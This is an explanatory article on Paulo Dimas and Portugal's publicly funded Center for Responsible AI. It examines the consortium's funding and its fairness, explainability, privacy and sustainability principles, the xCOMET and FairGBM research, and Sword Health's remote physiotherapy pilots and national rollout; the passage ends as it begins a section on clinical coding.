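# Paulo Dimas and the "responsible by design" products of Portugal's Center for Responsible AI

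## What does Dimas mean by "responsible by design", and what was the Center set up to do?

Paulo Dimas is a Portuguese technology executive who heads the Center for Responsible AI, a consortium of start-ups, research centres and large companies that develops artificial intelligence products with the help of public recovery money. The name also refers to a non-profit association, of which Dimas is chief executive. The Center uses "responsible AI" to mean that products should be fair, explainable, private and sustainable, and that these aims should guide their development from the start. Companies use the term more loosely, for almost any effort to keep AI systems from harming the people they affect.

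"Responsible by design" is a reasonable description of the Center's aim, but it is not a quotation from Dimas. In *Center for Responsible AI*, the announcement of a talk at Lisbon's engineering school, Instituto Superior Técnico, Dimas (2024) described the mission as developing products "guided by the principles and technologies of Responsible AI". This is a fairly modest commitment, because it requires a team to work with the principles in mind but doesn't specify what the finished product has to demonstrate.

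Dimas came to this work from product development. He had worked as a user experience designer and co-founded start-ups before joining Unbabel, a company that combines machine translation with human editors. The business directory The Org dates his arrival to September 2015, when Unbabel had 12 people. He was first its head of product and later its vice-president of product innovation. He became chief executive of the Center in April 2023. By March 2026 he had a third role. The community group AI.PT listed him in a Lisbon meetup programme as founder of Halo NeuroAI as well as head of the Center. Halo, a communication device for people who have lost their speech, began as one of the Center's own products, so Dimas has a personal stake in part of the portfolio he represents.

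### The consortium and its money

Unbabel (2022) announced the consortium that November, during the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. Dimas called it "the largest Center for Responsible AI in the world". The members promised 21 new AI products, €250 million in exports by 2030, more than 210 skilled jobs and 132 master's and doctoral degrees.

Eleven start-ups joined at the launch. Two of them, the financial fraud detection company Feedzai and the remote physiotherapy company Sword Health, were already "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. The smaller ones included Priberam, a language technology company, and NeuralShift. Eight research centres also joined, including the Champalimaud Foundation and INESC-ID, a computing institute in Lisbon. So did the law firm Vieira de Almeida (VdA) and five large organisations that were meant to adopt the products: the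 drug company BIAL, São João hospital in Porto, the hospital group Luz Saúde, the hotel group Pestana and the retailer Sonae. One start-up, Apres, was no longer listed by the following May.

Most of the Center's money is public and comes from Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan (PRR), the national part of the European Union's pandemic recovery programme. INESC-ID's *Center for Responsible AI* (2026), a project sheet, puts total planned investment at €77.7 million. Mais Transparência's *Center for Responsible AI*, a page on the government's spending portal, records a grant of €51.49 million, about two-thirds of the total. The members were to find the rest. By 19 May 2026 the state had paid out €42.71 million, or 83% of the grant.

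Unbabel, which led the consortium, received a disproportionate share of the grant. Members had received €37.75 million by late August 2025, according to ECO News' *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel's AI consortium* (2025). Unbabel's share was €14.13 million, more than twice what Sword Health got (€6.57 million), and Priberam came third with €2.38 million.

In 2025, the American translation company TransPerfect bought Unbabel, another translation company, which had designed and led the consortium. The Center asked IAPMEI, the public agency that coordinates the PRR's large business innovation projects, to approve a new lead company. The Center would not confirm the name, but ECO News identified it as the physiotherapy company Sword Health, and by February 2026 INESC-ID's sheet listed Sword Health as leader. The project's end date had also moved from December 2025 to 30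 June 2026. Dimas stayed on as head of the association and spokesman for the consortium.

The Center set up bodies to oversee its commitment to responsible AI. Unbabel's *Responsible artificial intelligence in Portugal appoints board* (2023) listed a scientific council, a three-member ethics council, and an executive committee that included Dimas. Two members of the ethics council came from outside the consortium: Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, and Pedro Conceição of the United Nations Development Programme. The third, Helena Moniz, was president of the European Association for Machine Translation and an Unbabel author on the Center's 2024 project paper.

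### The four principles

The list of principles has changed over the years, with privacy sometimes included and sometimes left out. At the 2022 launch, Unbabel named fairness, explainability and sustainability. Six months later it named four principles, with privacy second. *Augmenting Human Communication with AI* (Farinha, 2025), a slide deck by the Center's product lead, returns to three "pillars" without privacy, which appears only in a later diagram of how the consortium's technologies, members and markets fit together.

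Dimas gives his reasons for the principles most directly in *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha et al., 2024), a two-page paper he wrote with nine Unbabel colleagues. They argue that AI can do harm by jeopardising privacy, adding to carbon emissions and operating so opaquely that people cannot follow its decisions. These harms correspond to the principles of privacy, sustainability and explainability, but none corresponds to fairness. Fairness appears in the mission statement, whose aim is "explainable, fair, trustworthy, and sustainable" products, and in the title of a research area, but the paper does not explain who suffers when a product is unfair. This is a little odd, because two years earlier Unbabel had put fairness "at the heart" of the investment. Fuller definitions are available only from the Center's members.

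Fairness means that a system does not treat particular groups of people systematically worse, or make mistakes about them more often. In Priberam's *NextGenAI*, a description of the project's aims, the task is to "detect and reduce bias and negative impacts to protected groups". A system can be accurate overall and still be unfair. For example, a fraud filter might wrongly block 1% of honest customers overall but 3% of those over 70, and nobody would notice unless someone counted the errors separately by age.

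A system is explainable if it can show people why it produced a particular output. In Priberam's version, systems should explain their decisions and learn from the people who use them. *Center for Responsible AI*, by LUMLIS, a machine learning research unit at Instituto Superior Técnico, adds that the explanations should also serve non-experts. This standard is much harder to meet, because a chart that helps an engineer debug a model may not help a patient or a bank customer understand its output.

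To protect privacy, the LUMLIS researchers set out to build systems that comply with data policies and use "confidential" computing, techniques that protect data even while a processor is working on it. Priberam lists "safekeeping of data privacy" last among its aims, after digital transformation and access to information, as one example of responsible use.

Sustainability mostly means using less energy. An AI model uses electricity while it learns from data and every time it runs, so a smaller or better-designed model can save power for as long as it is in use. LUMLIS refers to methods that need less energy and less data. The consortium also committed to a way of certifying the energy use of AI systems, which INESC-ID's sheet lists among the project's objectives. The other objectives on that sheet concern exports, jobs, degrees, cohesion between regions and Portugal's influence on European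 rules, and none is a target for fairness, explainability or privacy.

This leaves the principles rather loose as standards. "Reduce bias" is not tied to a particular measure of bias or a tolerable level, so a product team could satisfy the wording with either a serious audit or a brief check.

VdA has done the most to turn the principles into steps that a developer could follow. Its legal and ethical guide, *Beyond the AI Act* (2026), produced under the Center, works through 52 questions. Many of those in the first chapter begin "How can the AI system be designed" and cover upholding fundamental rights, protecting personal data, limiting environmental damage and letting humans oversee the system. Each question comes with a goal, a checklist, a note of the expertise required and a table of risks. The developer rates the likelihood and severity of each harm, combines the two into a score and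 writes down a way to reduce or remove the risk.

That is a method for responsibility by design. But VdA published the guide in July 2026, just after the funded project's end date, so the product teams cannot have worked from the finished text, though they may have had some of its content earlier. VdA says its work under the Center included legal and ethical feasibility studies of the products, as well as criteria and methods covering privacy, bias and sustainability.

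### How a product pod works

The Center's main organisational idea is the product pod, a small group within the consortium that develops one product. As Henriques and colleagues describe it, a start-up brings a problem it must solve before it can sell a product, and research centres take it on as a research question. A "technology taker" (a hospital, a retailer or a hotel group) takes part from the beginning as the prospective user. The pods are meant to get laboratory results to market faster and to give researchers problems that somebody needs solved. By mid-2024 the consortium had 18 pods.

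Halo's pod shows how the work is divided. In Farinha's slides, Unbabel is the start-up, five research centres provide the science, and São João hospital represents the market.

Alongside the pods, the Center ran a second stream of research projects that might have no immediate commercial use. Henriques and colleagues sort these into five areas, three of which are named after the principles: energy-efficient and sustainable AI, privacy-preserving AI, and transparent, fair and explainable AI. The other two concern language and conversation. Much of the work on the principles therefore took place next to product development, in the hope that products would use it later. The separation was not strict, since the pods were also supposed to use responsible AI technologies and the same research centres worked in both streams. Still, the pod as the paper describes it has a member responsible for judging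 whether the product is useful, but nobody with that responsibility for fairness. The summary on Mais Transparência calls the large companies' part in the commercial validation of the products "crucial" and mentions no other kind of validation.

Dimas cites the start-up NeuralShift as proof that the arrangement works. In Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a report of the July interview, he said that NeuralShift "basically started" at the Center and then found its market. By his account, VdA's involvement built trust in the technology, and that trust let the company expand across the country and partner with INESC-ID. He put its growth at "tenfold per year", on the way to €1 million in annual turnover.

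The story is plausible, and it suggests something the pod diagram doesn't show, that a respected first partner may be worth as much to a young company as the research. If revenue grew tenfold in a year to €1 million, it was about €100,000 the year before, and tenfold growth is much easier from there than from €10 million. NeuralShift was also already a named member at the launch in 2022, so "started at the Center" presumably refers to the product and not the company. We learn little about the four principles from the example, because Dimas did not explain in the interview what the product does or how it was made fair or explainable. A law firm's backing gives other customers a reason to trust a tool, but it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong.

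The rest of the portfolio is much the same. Dimas told Lusa, in a companion report from the same interview, that the consortium had about 18 products with direct applications, plus Green Score, a tool for the energy efficiency of models. The table lists those that Dimas, his colleagues or VdA have described, and shows which of the four principles, if any, each description mentions.

| Firm | Product | Sector | Principle in the description | Described by |
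|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbabel | Translation for High Risk Content | Fields where critical translation errors are unacceptable | None by name; the aim is to avoid critical errors | Henriques and colleagues |
| Unbabel, then a spin-off | Halo, communication for people with motor neurone disease (ALS) | Health | None | Farinha |
| Sword Health | Telerehabilitation (physiotherapy at home with remote supervision) | Health | None | Lusa |
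| Priberam | Coding of clinical records | Health | None | Lusa |
| Not named | Green Score | Any user of AI models | Sustainability | Lusa |
| VdA | *Beyond the AI Act* and related services | Law and compliance | Privacy and sustainability, with human oversight and fundamental rights | VdA |

The two entries clearly linked to the principles are a measuring tool and a legal guide. Dimas recommends the products that people use directly on other grounds, saying that patients wait less and doctors get through more work. His descriptions show which benefits he emphasizes when he wants to persuade people that the Center succeeded, though a short description in a news interview can leave out properties that a product has.

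### "Or else they die"

Dimas told Lusa that the consortium is "absolutely" obsessed with products because they have to prove themselves in the real world: "either they are used, or they create economic value, or else they die". In the companion report, the first principle he gives is that products must have an impact, be exportable and create economic value. He expects them to bring in €39 million in 2027. Neither report mentions fairness or explainability.

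The Center has argued since the beginning that this test and the four principles support each other. Henriques and colleagues argue that AI's risks keep it out of fields such as the life sciences, where a wrong decision can endanger lives. If so, a company that makes its system safer can enter a market otherwise closed to it. At the launch, Unbabel gave the example of clinical translation, where fewer errors could allow AI to handle documents from vaccine trials that would otherwise be too risky to entrust to it. Even a scrupulously fair product also does no good if it goes unused. Publicly funded research has produced many prototypes that were abandoned when the grant ended, and Dimas's impatience with that is easy to understand.

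The argument is stronger for some principles than for others. Whoever pays the electricity bill has a reason to want an efficient model. Explanations can also help sell a product, at least when the buyer is the person who needs them, such as a doctor who has to check a suggestion before signing it. The argument is weaker for fairness. When a bank's fraud filter blocks honest customers' cards, the bank may lose very little by ignoring those customers if they belong to a small group. The argument is also weaker for privacy, because users may not learn of a leak for years. A product could therefore pass Dimas's test while failing two of the Center's four principles, and sales figures would not show the failure.

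Dimas gives another reason to doubt that a product's survival measures its quality. His main complaint in the Lusa interview is that most public calls for proposals in Portugal, above all in health, are "not designed for startups" but for large consultancy firms. He called this "a curse that haunts us". If he is right, a good product from a small company can fail because of how hospitals buy products, while a mediocre one from an established supplier can survive.

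Regulators might enforce fairness or privacy if the market does not reliably do so. Influencing European rules was one of the Center's founding objectives, and by 2024 it had published a letter of recommendations on the EU AI Act, the European law that sets obligations for AI systems according to their risk. In *Criar um organismo internacional para supervisionar a IA será "muito difícil"* (2026), an interview published by Jornal de Negócios on 16 October, Dimas said that an international body to supervise AI would be very difficult to create because the United States, China and Europe take such different approaches. He also asked for more pragmatic rules that can keep up with the technology. The start-ups he speaks for would have to comply with such rules, so he has both practical knowledge of them and a commercial interest in them.

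## How were fairness and explainability built into translation and fraud detection?

Dimas and his colleagues chose Unbabel's "Translation for High Risk Content", which is meant for fields where a critical error is unacceptable, as their example of a product pod. Henriques and colleagues don't explain how it works or how often it fails. But the only scientific paper they cite from the project, *xCOMET* (2023) by Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, addresses the central problem of finding serious translation mistakes automatically. The paper acknowledges the Center's PRR grant alongside European and Portuguese research funding.

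Five of the paper's six authors worked at consortium members, and the sixth, Pierre Colombo, was at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec. Nuno Guerreiro, Ricardo Rei, Daan van Stigt and André Martins were at Unbabel, and all but van Stigt also had posts at Portuguese research centres in the consortium. Martins also sat on the Center's executive committee. Luisa Coheur was at INESC-ID and Instituto Superior Técnico.

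### How xCOMET grades a translation

xCOMET is a "metric", the field's word for a program that estimates how good a translation is. Most earlier metrics of this kind give each sentence a single number, which doesn't help a translator who wants to know which word to fix. xCOMET gives a number too, but it also marks the words that look wrong and grades each error as minor, major or critical.

The model takes as input the translation together with the original sentence, a human reference translation, or both. When a reference is available, it runs three times, once with each combination. Each run produces an overall score, typically between 0 and 1, and a severity label for each word fragment in the translation. The program averages the labels' probabilities over the three runs, then joins neighbouring errors into a span and assigns it the worst severity it contains.

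The marked errors then become a score, using penalties from a scheme that professional translators apply by hand. A minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 10:

score = (25 − minor errors − 5 × major errors − 10 × critical errors) / 25

The score cannot fall below zero. In an invented example, a leaflet tells patients to take 5 mg of a drug, but the translation has 50 mg and a misplaced comma. If xCOMET marks one critical and one minor error, the penalty is 11 and the score is 14/25, or 0.56. This error-based score counts for two-ninths of the final result. The overall score from the original alone counts for one-ninth, and the two overall scores that use the reference count for a third each. If those three scores were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70, the final result would be 0.68.

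For medical texts, the error spans are more useful than the total score. The formula gives 0.6 both to a translation whose only error is critical and to one with ten trivial errors, such as misplaced commas. A hospital can tolerate the trivial errors but not the critical one, so a product for high-risk content would have to stop at any critical span, whatever the total score.

### What the marks explain

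The spans show a reviewer where to look and how serious the problem may be, but not why the words are wrong, what kind of mistake they contain or what the right translation would be. Omissions are even harder to show, because xCOMET can only label words that are in the translation. If the translation leaves out a warning, the model can at most mark something nearby.

The spans also only partly explain the final score. One part of the network produces the overall scores and another labels the words, and the design doesn't guarantee that they agree. They mostly do, and in the larger of the two versions, the score calculated from the spans has a correlation of about 0.8 with the overall scores. Guerreiro and colleagues cautiously call the spans "a potential lens" on the model's judgements. A sentence could still get a poor score with nothing marked in it, which would leave the reviewer without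 an explanation.

To test xCOMET's accuracy, the team compared its output with professional translators' annotations of news texts, translated from Chinese into English and from English into German and Russian. The larger version ranked translations slightly more like the professionals than the previous year's best metric did, but the error spans it marked matched theirs much less closely. It scored 0.28 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of marks that are correct with the share of real errors they cover. Without a reference translation it scored 0.255, which is more relevant to a product because a company that already has a good human translation doesn't need a machine one. GPT-4 scored 0.262 in October 2023, but language models have improved so much since that the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

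A score of 0.28 is low for a tool whose marks are supposed to be the explanation, even though a score near 1 isn't realistic because translators disagree about where an error begins and ends. The researchers also merged critical errors with major ones before scoring, to match the annotation guidelines, so the test can't show whether xCOMET tells the two apart. A high-risk product needs that ability most.

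Their stress test is closer to the product's purpose. The team took English translations in which xCOMET had found no errors, planted serious mistakes in them and counted how many still passed as error-free. In text translated from Chinese, the larger version missed 0.2% of negation errors, 2.9% of wrong numbers, 6.9% of wrong names and 17% of the errors created by having another model fill in masked text. In text translated from Hebrew, it missed none of the wrong numbers but 4.9% of the negation errors.

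These are good results, particularly because earlier versions of the metric were weak on numbers and names. Whether they are good enough depends on how people use the metric. If human translators checked only the sentences that xCOMET flagged, about 29 of every 1,000 wrong numbers would reach the reader, based on the rate for Chinese.

### Later tests and gender bias

These results come from the metric's developers. The main outside forum for testing such tools is WMT, an annual machine translation conference where teams run their systems on the same texts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the findings of WMT's 2025 evaluation task, subtitled "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help". Both points matter for xCOMET because its developers had detailed error annotations for only 14 language pairs, and a working translation product normally has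 no reference translations. Researchers still treat xCOMET as a point of comparison or departure. For example, *Pterodactyl* (November 2026), a paper on efficient translation evaluation, cites it.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that their automatic rankings might favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. Human evaluation, which they consider more reliable, would replace those rankings. If Unbabel's product used xCOMET to pick its translations, a high xCOMET score would likewise no longer be independent evidence that the translations were good.

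Metrics that score translations can also be unfair. English often leaves a person's gender open where Portuguese requires a masculine or feminine form, so "the doctor" becomes either *o médico* or *a médica*. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested leading metrics that work without a reference translation. When the original did not disclose a person's gender, the metrics gave masculine translations higher scores than feminine ones and penalised gender-neutral wording. Even when the context made the gender clear, metrics that could use that context favoured the wrong form more often for women than for men.

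Developers use such metrics to filter training data for translation systems and to select the systems' output, and Zaranis and colleagues found that a biased metric affects both. Without anyone intending it, a clinic's translated letters could then refer to female doctors as men more often than they refer to male doctors as women.

Zaranis and colleagues worked at the Instituto de Telecomunicações and Instituto Superior Técnico, both consortium members, and Martins co-wrote both their paper and *xCOMET*. So by October 2024 researchers close to the Center knew that tools of this kind could make a translation product unfair. *FairQE* (2026) has since proposed using several cooperating AI agents to reduce the bias. xCOMET's stress tests cover numbers, names and negation but not gender, so they don't show whether Unbabel's product had the problem.

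### Training a fraud detector under a fairness constraint

Feedzai's researchers developed FairGBM, a method that trains a fraud detector to make a certain kind of mistake equally often for different groups of people (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, *FairGBM*, 2022). They designed it for gradient-boosted decision trees, a common type of model for data in tables. A decision tree sorts bank applications using simple questions, such as how many applications arrived in the last hour. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

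A false positive hurts an honest customer by flagging a legitimate application as fraud. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate applications flagged. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 10,000 legitimate applicants under 50 and 10,000 aged 50 or over. If the rate is 2% for the younger group and 5% for the older group, the system wrongly flags 200 younger people and 500 older ones. The overall rate is 3.5%, so the system would still meet the 5% limit that applied at the real bank in Feedzai's study.

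Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the smallest prediction error, L(*f*). FairGBM adds a condition for every group:

minimise L(*f*), subject to: highest group's false positive rate − this group's false positive rate ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap that the developer will accept. If ε is one percentage point, the invented bank's model fails, because its gap is three points. During training, the program repeatedly adds a tree that reduces the sum of the prediction error and a penalty for the gap, then raises the penalty if the gap is still larger than ε.

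A false positive rate is based on a count, but boosting needs a measure that responds to small changes in scores. Suppose the system flags everyone whose fraud score is above zero. An honest applicant whose score falls from 2 to 1 is still a false positive, so the count stays the same even though the model is improving. To build the trees, Cruz and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function, log(1 + e^score), which falls from 2.13 to 1.31 in this example. They still use the real count to set the penalty, so the model is trained to meet the actual condition and not just its approximation.

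The condition requires equality between groups, not fewer mistakes, so a model that wrongly flagged 500 people in each group would satisfy it. Only the other half of the objective, the prediction error, discourages this outcome.

Cruz and colleagues tested the method on more than 500,000 online applications to a large European bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained models on the first six months of data, used the seventh month to choose among them and tested on the eighth. The table compares FairGBM with LightGBM, the standard software they built it on. A fairness of 100% means applicants under 50 and those 50 or over had equal false positive rates.

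| Weight on catching fraud when choosing a model | Method | Fairness | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | LightGBM | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| 75% | FairGBM | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| 95% | LightGBM | 36.0% | 67.3% |
| 95% | FairGBM | 80.2% | 66.6% |

In the last two rows, fairness more than doubled, and the loss in fraud detection was small enough to be due to chance. One competing method came closer to equality, at 98.4%, but caught less than a quarter of the fraud. FairGBM was also tested on five large datasets from a US census survey, where the task was to predict things like income and employment while treating men and women equally. It had the best results on two and tied with at least one competitor on the other three. Training FairGBM took roughly twice as long as training LightGBM.

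This is solid evidence that the method works on past data, but it comes from one bank, one month of test data and two age groups. It doesn't show that any bank's customers were treated better as a result. FairGBM also doesn't give a reason to the person whose application it flags. Feedzai's *Ethical AI Policy* commits the company to both transparency and fairness, but this method addresses only fairness.

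### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

Nine months later, FairGBM's lead author published a study that casts doubt on the need for such methods. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared them with postprocessing, a much simpler remedy. The developer trains the most accurate model possible without considering fairness, then sets a different threshold for each group. At the invented bank, this would mean requiring a higher fraud score before flagging an older applicant.

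Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to this remedy. Researchers had usually required it to achieve exact equality while allowing their own methods some slack, and the methods often started from models of different quality. To correct for this, they "unprocessed" every model. They took a model trained for fairness and reset its thresholds purely for accuracy, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then picked the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of fairness.

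They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of model and method. FairGBM was among the best of the methods that act during training. But adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every method they tested, at every level of fairness. Training for fairness still helped on three of the five main datasets, where the most accurate starting model came from a fairness method because it had produced better scores.

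Cruz and Hardt's result doesn't directly overturn Feedzai's bank study, because they used survey data, measured accuracy instead of fraud caught, and required groups to have equal rates of correct detection as well as equal false positive rates. They also left out text and images, so their result doesn't cover gender bias in translation, where there is no obvious threshold to move.

Separate thresholds also have a practical problem, which Cruz and colleagues had raised in the FairGBM paper. The system must know each person's group when it makes the decision. A bank knows its applicants' ages but usually not their ethnicity, and it may not want to defend an openly different standard for each group. FairGBM needs group information only during training.

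Even so, the study weakens the case for responsible by design, because adding fairness afterwards seems to work at least as well for data in tables. A more modest version of the idea still holds. Somebody has to collect the data on groups, count each group's errors separately and decide how large a gap is acceptable, and this is much easier if the team has planned for it from the start.

### Feedzai's part in the Center

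FairGBM is Feedzai's work, not the Center's. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a different project, CAMELOT, which European regional funds and Portugal's science foundation helped to finance. Feedzai led that project from 2020 to 2022, according to CMU Portugal's *European Central Bank Selects Feedzai to safeguard the Digital Euro*. The paper appeared two months before the consortium's public launch. Feedzai continued its fairness research afterwards. For example, Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) built open-source software for comparing fairness methods, described in *Aequitas Flow*. Feedzai's membership in the consortium is not enough to make that work a result of the Center.

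Feedzai's contribution was people and reputation. At the launch, its co-founder Pedro Bizarro promised AI that would be "less biased, more explainable, more efficient". In 2023 Unbabel listed Bizarro on the Center's general council and Pedro Saleiro, Feedzai's director of AI research, on its scientific council. Both co-wrote the FairGBM paper, so the Center had access to expertise in fairness.

Feedzai's later role is less clear. Henriques and colleagues still counted it among the start-ups in mid-2024, but by February 2025 Farinha had grouped it with the client companies. In October 2025 ECO News left it out of a list of 12 members. This doesn't prove that Feedzai had left, since the list also omits the data company YData, which had described itself as a funded beneficiary less than a year before (YData, 2024), and INESC-ID (2026) was still referring to 25 partners the following February.

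Feedzai's PRR money probably came from a project other than the Center's. Mais Transparência's *Beneficiary form* (2026) shows that Feedzai had received €6.16 million for a single PRR project by February 2026, but does not name the project. In August 2025, ECO News ranked Priberam third among the Center's recipients, with €2.38 million, so Feedzai could not have received more than that from the Center by then. To reach €6.16 million through the Center, Feedzai would have needed at least three-quarters of everything the Center's project paid out over the next nine months. If the money did come from another project, Feedzai helped to found and guide the Center without being paid by it to build a product.

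## What did the health products do for patients, and how well was that tested?

Dimas's most striking claims about patients concern Sword Health's telerehabilitation, in which patients exercise at home while software tracks their movements and a physiotherapist supervises remotely.

### How the treatment works

Patients first answer questions about their symptoms, according to Sword Health's Portuguese website. A physiotherapist reviews the answers with a clinical team and draws up a plan, and the company sends a kit to the patient's home. Patients can then do as many guided sessions as they like.

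*Sword Health* (2021), a profile by the European Investment Fund (EIF), describes the technology as it was then. The patient wears motion trackers that send data wirelessly to a "digital therapist", a program that guides each exercise and gives feedback as the patient moves. A patient who should raise an arm to shoulder height, for instance, could learn at once that they had stopped too low. A physiotherapist can also view the data through a cloud service and manage the treatment there. The fund states that patients recover 20% faster, but it cites no study and helped to finance Sword, so that figure is closer to promotion than evidence.

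The software handles the repetitions, and people plan and adjust the treatment. According to Sword Health's *Rehabilitation for your patients*, each patient has a dedicated physiotherapist, and a team led by a physiatrist (a rehabilitation doctor) oversees the programme. Sábado's *Médicos vão poder prescrever fisioterapeuta em casa com inteligência artificial* reported that patients can also reach a clinical team through the device if something goes wrong.

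This is a sensible division of labour, and it suits the Center's principle of explainability. "Lift your arm higher" is an explanation a patient can use, and a physiotherapist can explain why the plan has changed. But it works only if physiotherapists have time to look at the data, and much of the saving from remote care presumably comes from each physiotherapist supervising more patients.

### Shorter waits in two pilots

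In the July interview, reported in Lusa's *State calls for tender not aimed at startups* (2026), Dimas said that about 200 patients, including people recovering from surgery or a stroke, had used the service in a pilot at São João hospital. Their wait for physiotherapy was 97% shorter than before. The team then extended the pilot to the Cova da Beira local health unit, where some patients who had faced a two-year wait could start within 10 days.

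If this is right, it was a real benefit. Someone facing a two-year wait for physiotherapy would otherwise have gone without treatment for those two years, so a remote programme could have left them better off even if it worked somewhat less well than face-to-face care.

The 97% is harder to interpret, because Dimas did not say how long patients at São João had waited before. The usual wait could have been 60 days, in which case a 97% cut would leave less than two days. It could also have been about 11 months, if the remote patients waited 10 days, as some did in Cova da Beira.

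Dimas also didn't mention a comparison group. Comparing the pilot with what came before has two weaknesses. Doctors presumably chose people who were well enough to exercise at home, while those who needed hands-on treatment stayed in the ordinary queue. A new service also starts with no queue, so its first 200 patients will get in quickly almost regardless of how good it is. Its capacity won't be tested until thousands of people want the same physiotherapists.

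The larger gap is that Dimas reported when patients started treatment but not whether they had less pain, moved better or returned to work. A hospital with more patients than places could have found this out fairly cheaply by allocating the places by lottery and measuring how well patients with and without a place could move after, say, three months. The difference would have shown what the remote service added.

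### From 200 patients to a national service

On 18 June 2026 Sword Health announced that doctors throughout Portugal's national health service (SNS) would be able to prescribe its programme, free to patients, from the following week. The programme covers common problems such as back, shoulder and knee pain. The company projected in *Sword partners with Portugal's NHS* that waits for treatment would fall by 97% and that the state would save about 45% compared with conventional care.

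The matching figures suggest that Sword took its projection from the São João pilot, but the announcement doesn't mention the pilot or give any other basis for the number. In news coverage, Tek Notícias' *Fisioterapia remota com IA da Sword Health chega ao SNS* (2026) described the 97% as Sword's own estimate, while Marques (2026), in *Unicórnio Sword traz fisioterapia digital para o SNS*, wrote only that people expected it. Two weeks later, Dimas said the pilot had achieved the same number.

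If the projection is based on the pilot, it is poorly supported. Dimas described the pilot's patients as people recovering from surgery or a stroke, whereas Sword's list for the national service consists of everyday aches and injuries, which may have quite different waiting times. Marques puts current waits at more than two months for many conditions. A 97% cut would reduce a two-month wait to about two days, and Sword would have to assess the patient, prepare a plan and deliver the kit in that time.

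The projected saving also calls for caution, because total spending depends on how many people are treated. *Setor Convencionado de Medicina Física e de Reabilitação* (2026), a monitoring report by the health regulator ERS, shows that the SNS spent €179.6 million on rehabilitation by contracted private providers in 2024, 59% more than in 2021. Prices had not changed, so the increase came from more treatment. If remote care cost 45% less per patient but twice as many people were treated, total spending would rise by 10%, though the extra treatment could be worth the money.

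The best argument for the agreement also comes from the regulator's figures. On the mainland, 150 municipalities (54%) had no contracted rehabilitation provider. In the Alentejo, a large and thinly populated region in the south, the share was 89%. Spending there was €2,597 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with €26,610 in the north, although some Alentejo residents may have received treatment elsewhere. A home-based service could reduce this inequality more than a new clinic in Lisbon would.

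Sword's contract is not exclusive, and other providers can join under the same arrangement. ACSS (2026), the agency that administers the health system, authorised it for 12 months, with possible automatic renewal, under standard terms that the government had published in February. In October, Cotrim (2026) reported in *Clínicas de reabilitação DyCare vão tratar doentes do SNS à distância* that the clinic company DyCare would also treat SNS patients remotely. The authorisation therefore shows that Sword met the conditions for joining, not that it had beaten a competitor in a trial. The only follow-up mentioned in the letter is registration and invoice checks.

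By 13 October, less than four months after the launch, the SNS had widened the service so that doctors could also prescribe Sword's programme for the pelvic floor, for example after childbirth or for endometriosis (Rocha, 2026, *Reabilitação do pavimento pélvico da tecnológica Sword passa a ser prescrita*). No patient could by then have finished the 12-month period that a first prescription covers. RTP's *Telemedicina procura responder a vazio de Medicina Física e Reabilitação* (2026) reported that a further million women should gain access to such remote care, a figure that counts potential users rather than patients treated.

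### Whether it works, and for whom

A shorter wait helps patients only if the treatment works. Sword says that 58 peer-reviewed clinical studies support its care and that it has treated close to a million people. That is much more research than most start-ups have, and it still counts even though Dimas's account of the pilots includes no published outcomes. But the number of studies doesn't show how many assigned patients to treatments at random, how many had Sword employees as authors, or how large the benefit was.

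The studies would also have to cover the right people. Sword's clients include a fifth of the Fortune 500, major health insurers and the US armed forces. People who get care through an employer are mostly of working age, and those who choose a digital programme are probably comfortable with technology. An 80-year-old in the Alentejo who lives alone and has never used a tablet may get a different result from the same kit.

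An average can hide differences between groups of patients. For example, if 800 of 1,000 patients were under 70 and 60% of each age group improved with ordinary physiotherapy, 600 would improve in total. If 70% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones improved with a remote programme, the total would be 640. The remote programme would look better overall even though fewer older patients improved. To find out whether this happens, Sword or the SNS would have to report improvement and drop-out rates separately by age, income and digital skill. They could also check whether the sensors wrongly "correct" some groups' movements more often than others'.

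Access to the service favours some patients over others. Prescriptions are entirely electronic and reach patients by text message or e-mail, according to the official manual for doctors, SPMS's *Prescrição Eletrónica de Medicina Física e de Reabilitação através da Telerreabilitação* (2026). Doctors can issue them only on the mainland, which excludes residents of Madeira and the Azores, although Sword's chief executive, Virgílio Bento, said that "all Portuguese citizens" could now count on the service.

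According to the manual, doctors use free text, rather than a code, to record the part of the body to be treated. Anyone who later wanted to compare results for knees and backs would first have to sort through what thousands of doctors had typed.

The Ordem dos Fisioterapeutas (2026), which regulates physiotherapists in Portugal, responded the day after the announcement. It welcomed better access but asked for the terms of the scheme, including who would be eligible, when patients would move to face-to-face care, which outcomes the SNS would measure, and how it would handle data protection and audits. It also insisted that nobody should present AI as a substitute for physiotherapy. Physiotherapists have jobs to protect, so some scepticism is predictable. But a careful buyer would ask the same questions, and the regulator still had to ask them only days before the service began.

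### Coding hospital records twice as fast

Dimas's second example from São João is a product by Priberam. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge report, and a coder then translates its diagnoses and procedures into standard codes. In the international system ICD-10, for example, J18.9 means pneumonia from an unspecified organism. Nascimento Teixeira, Leitão and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can ChatGPT Support Clinical Coding Using the ICD-10-CM/PCS?* that hospital funding and studies of disease are based on these codes. If coders overlook diabetes in many records, a hospital's patients appear healthier than they are, and the hospital may receive too little money to treat them.

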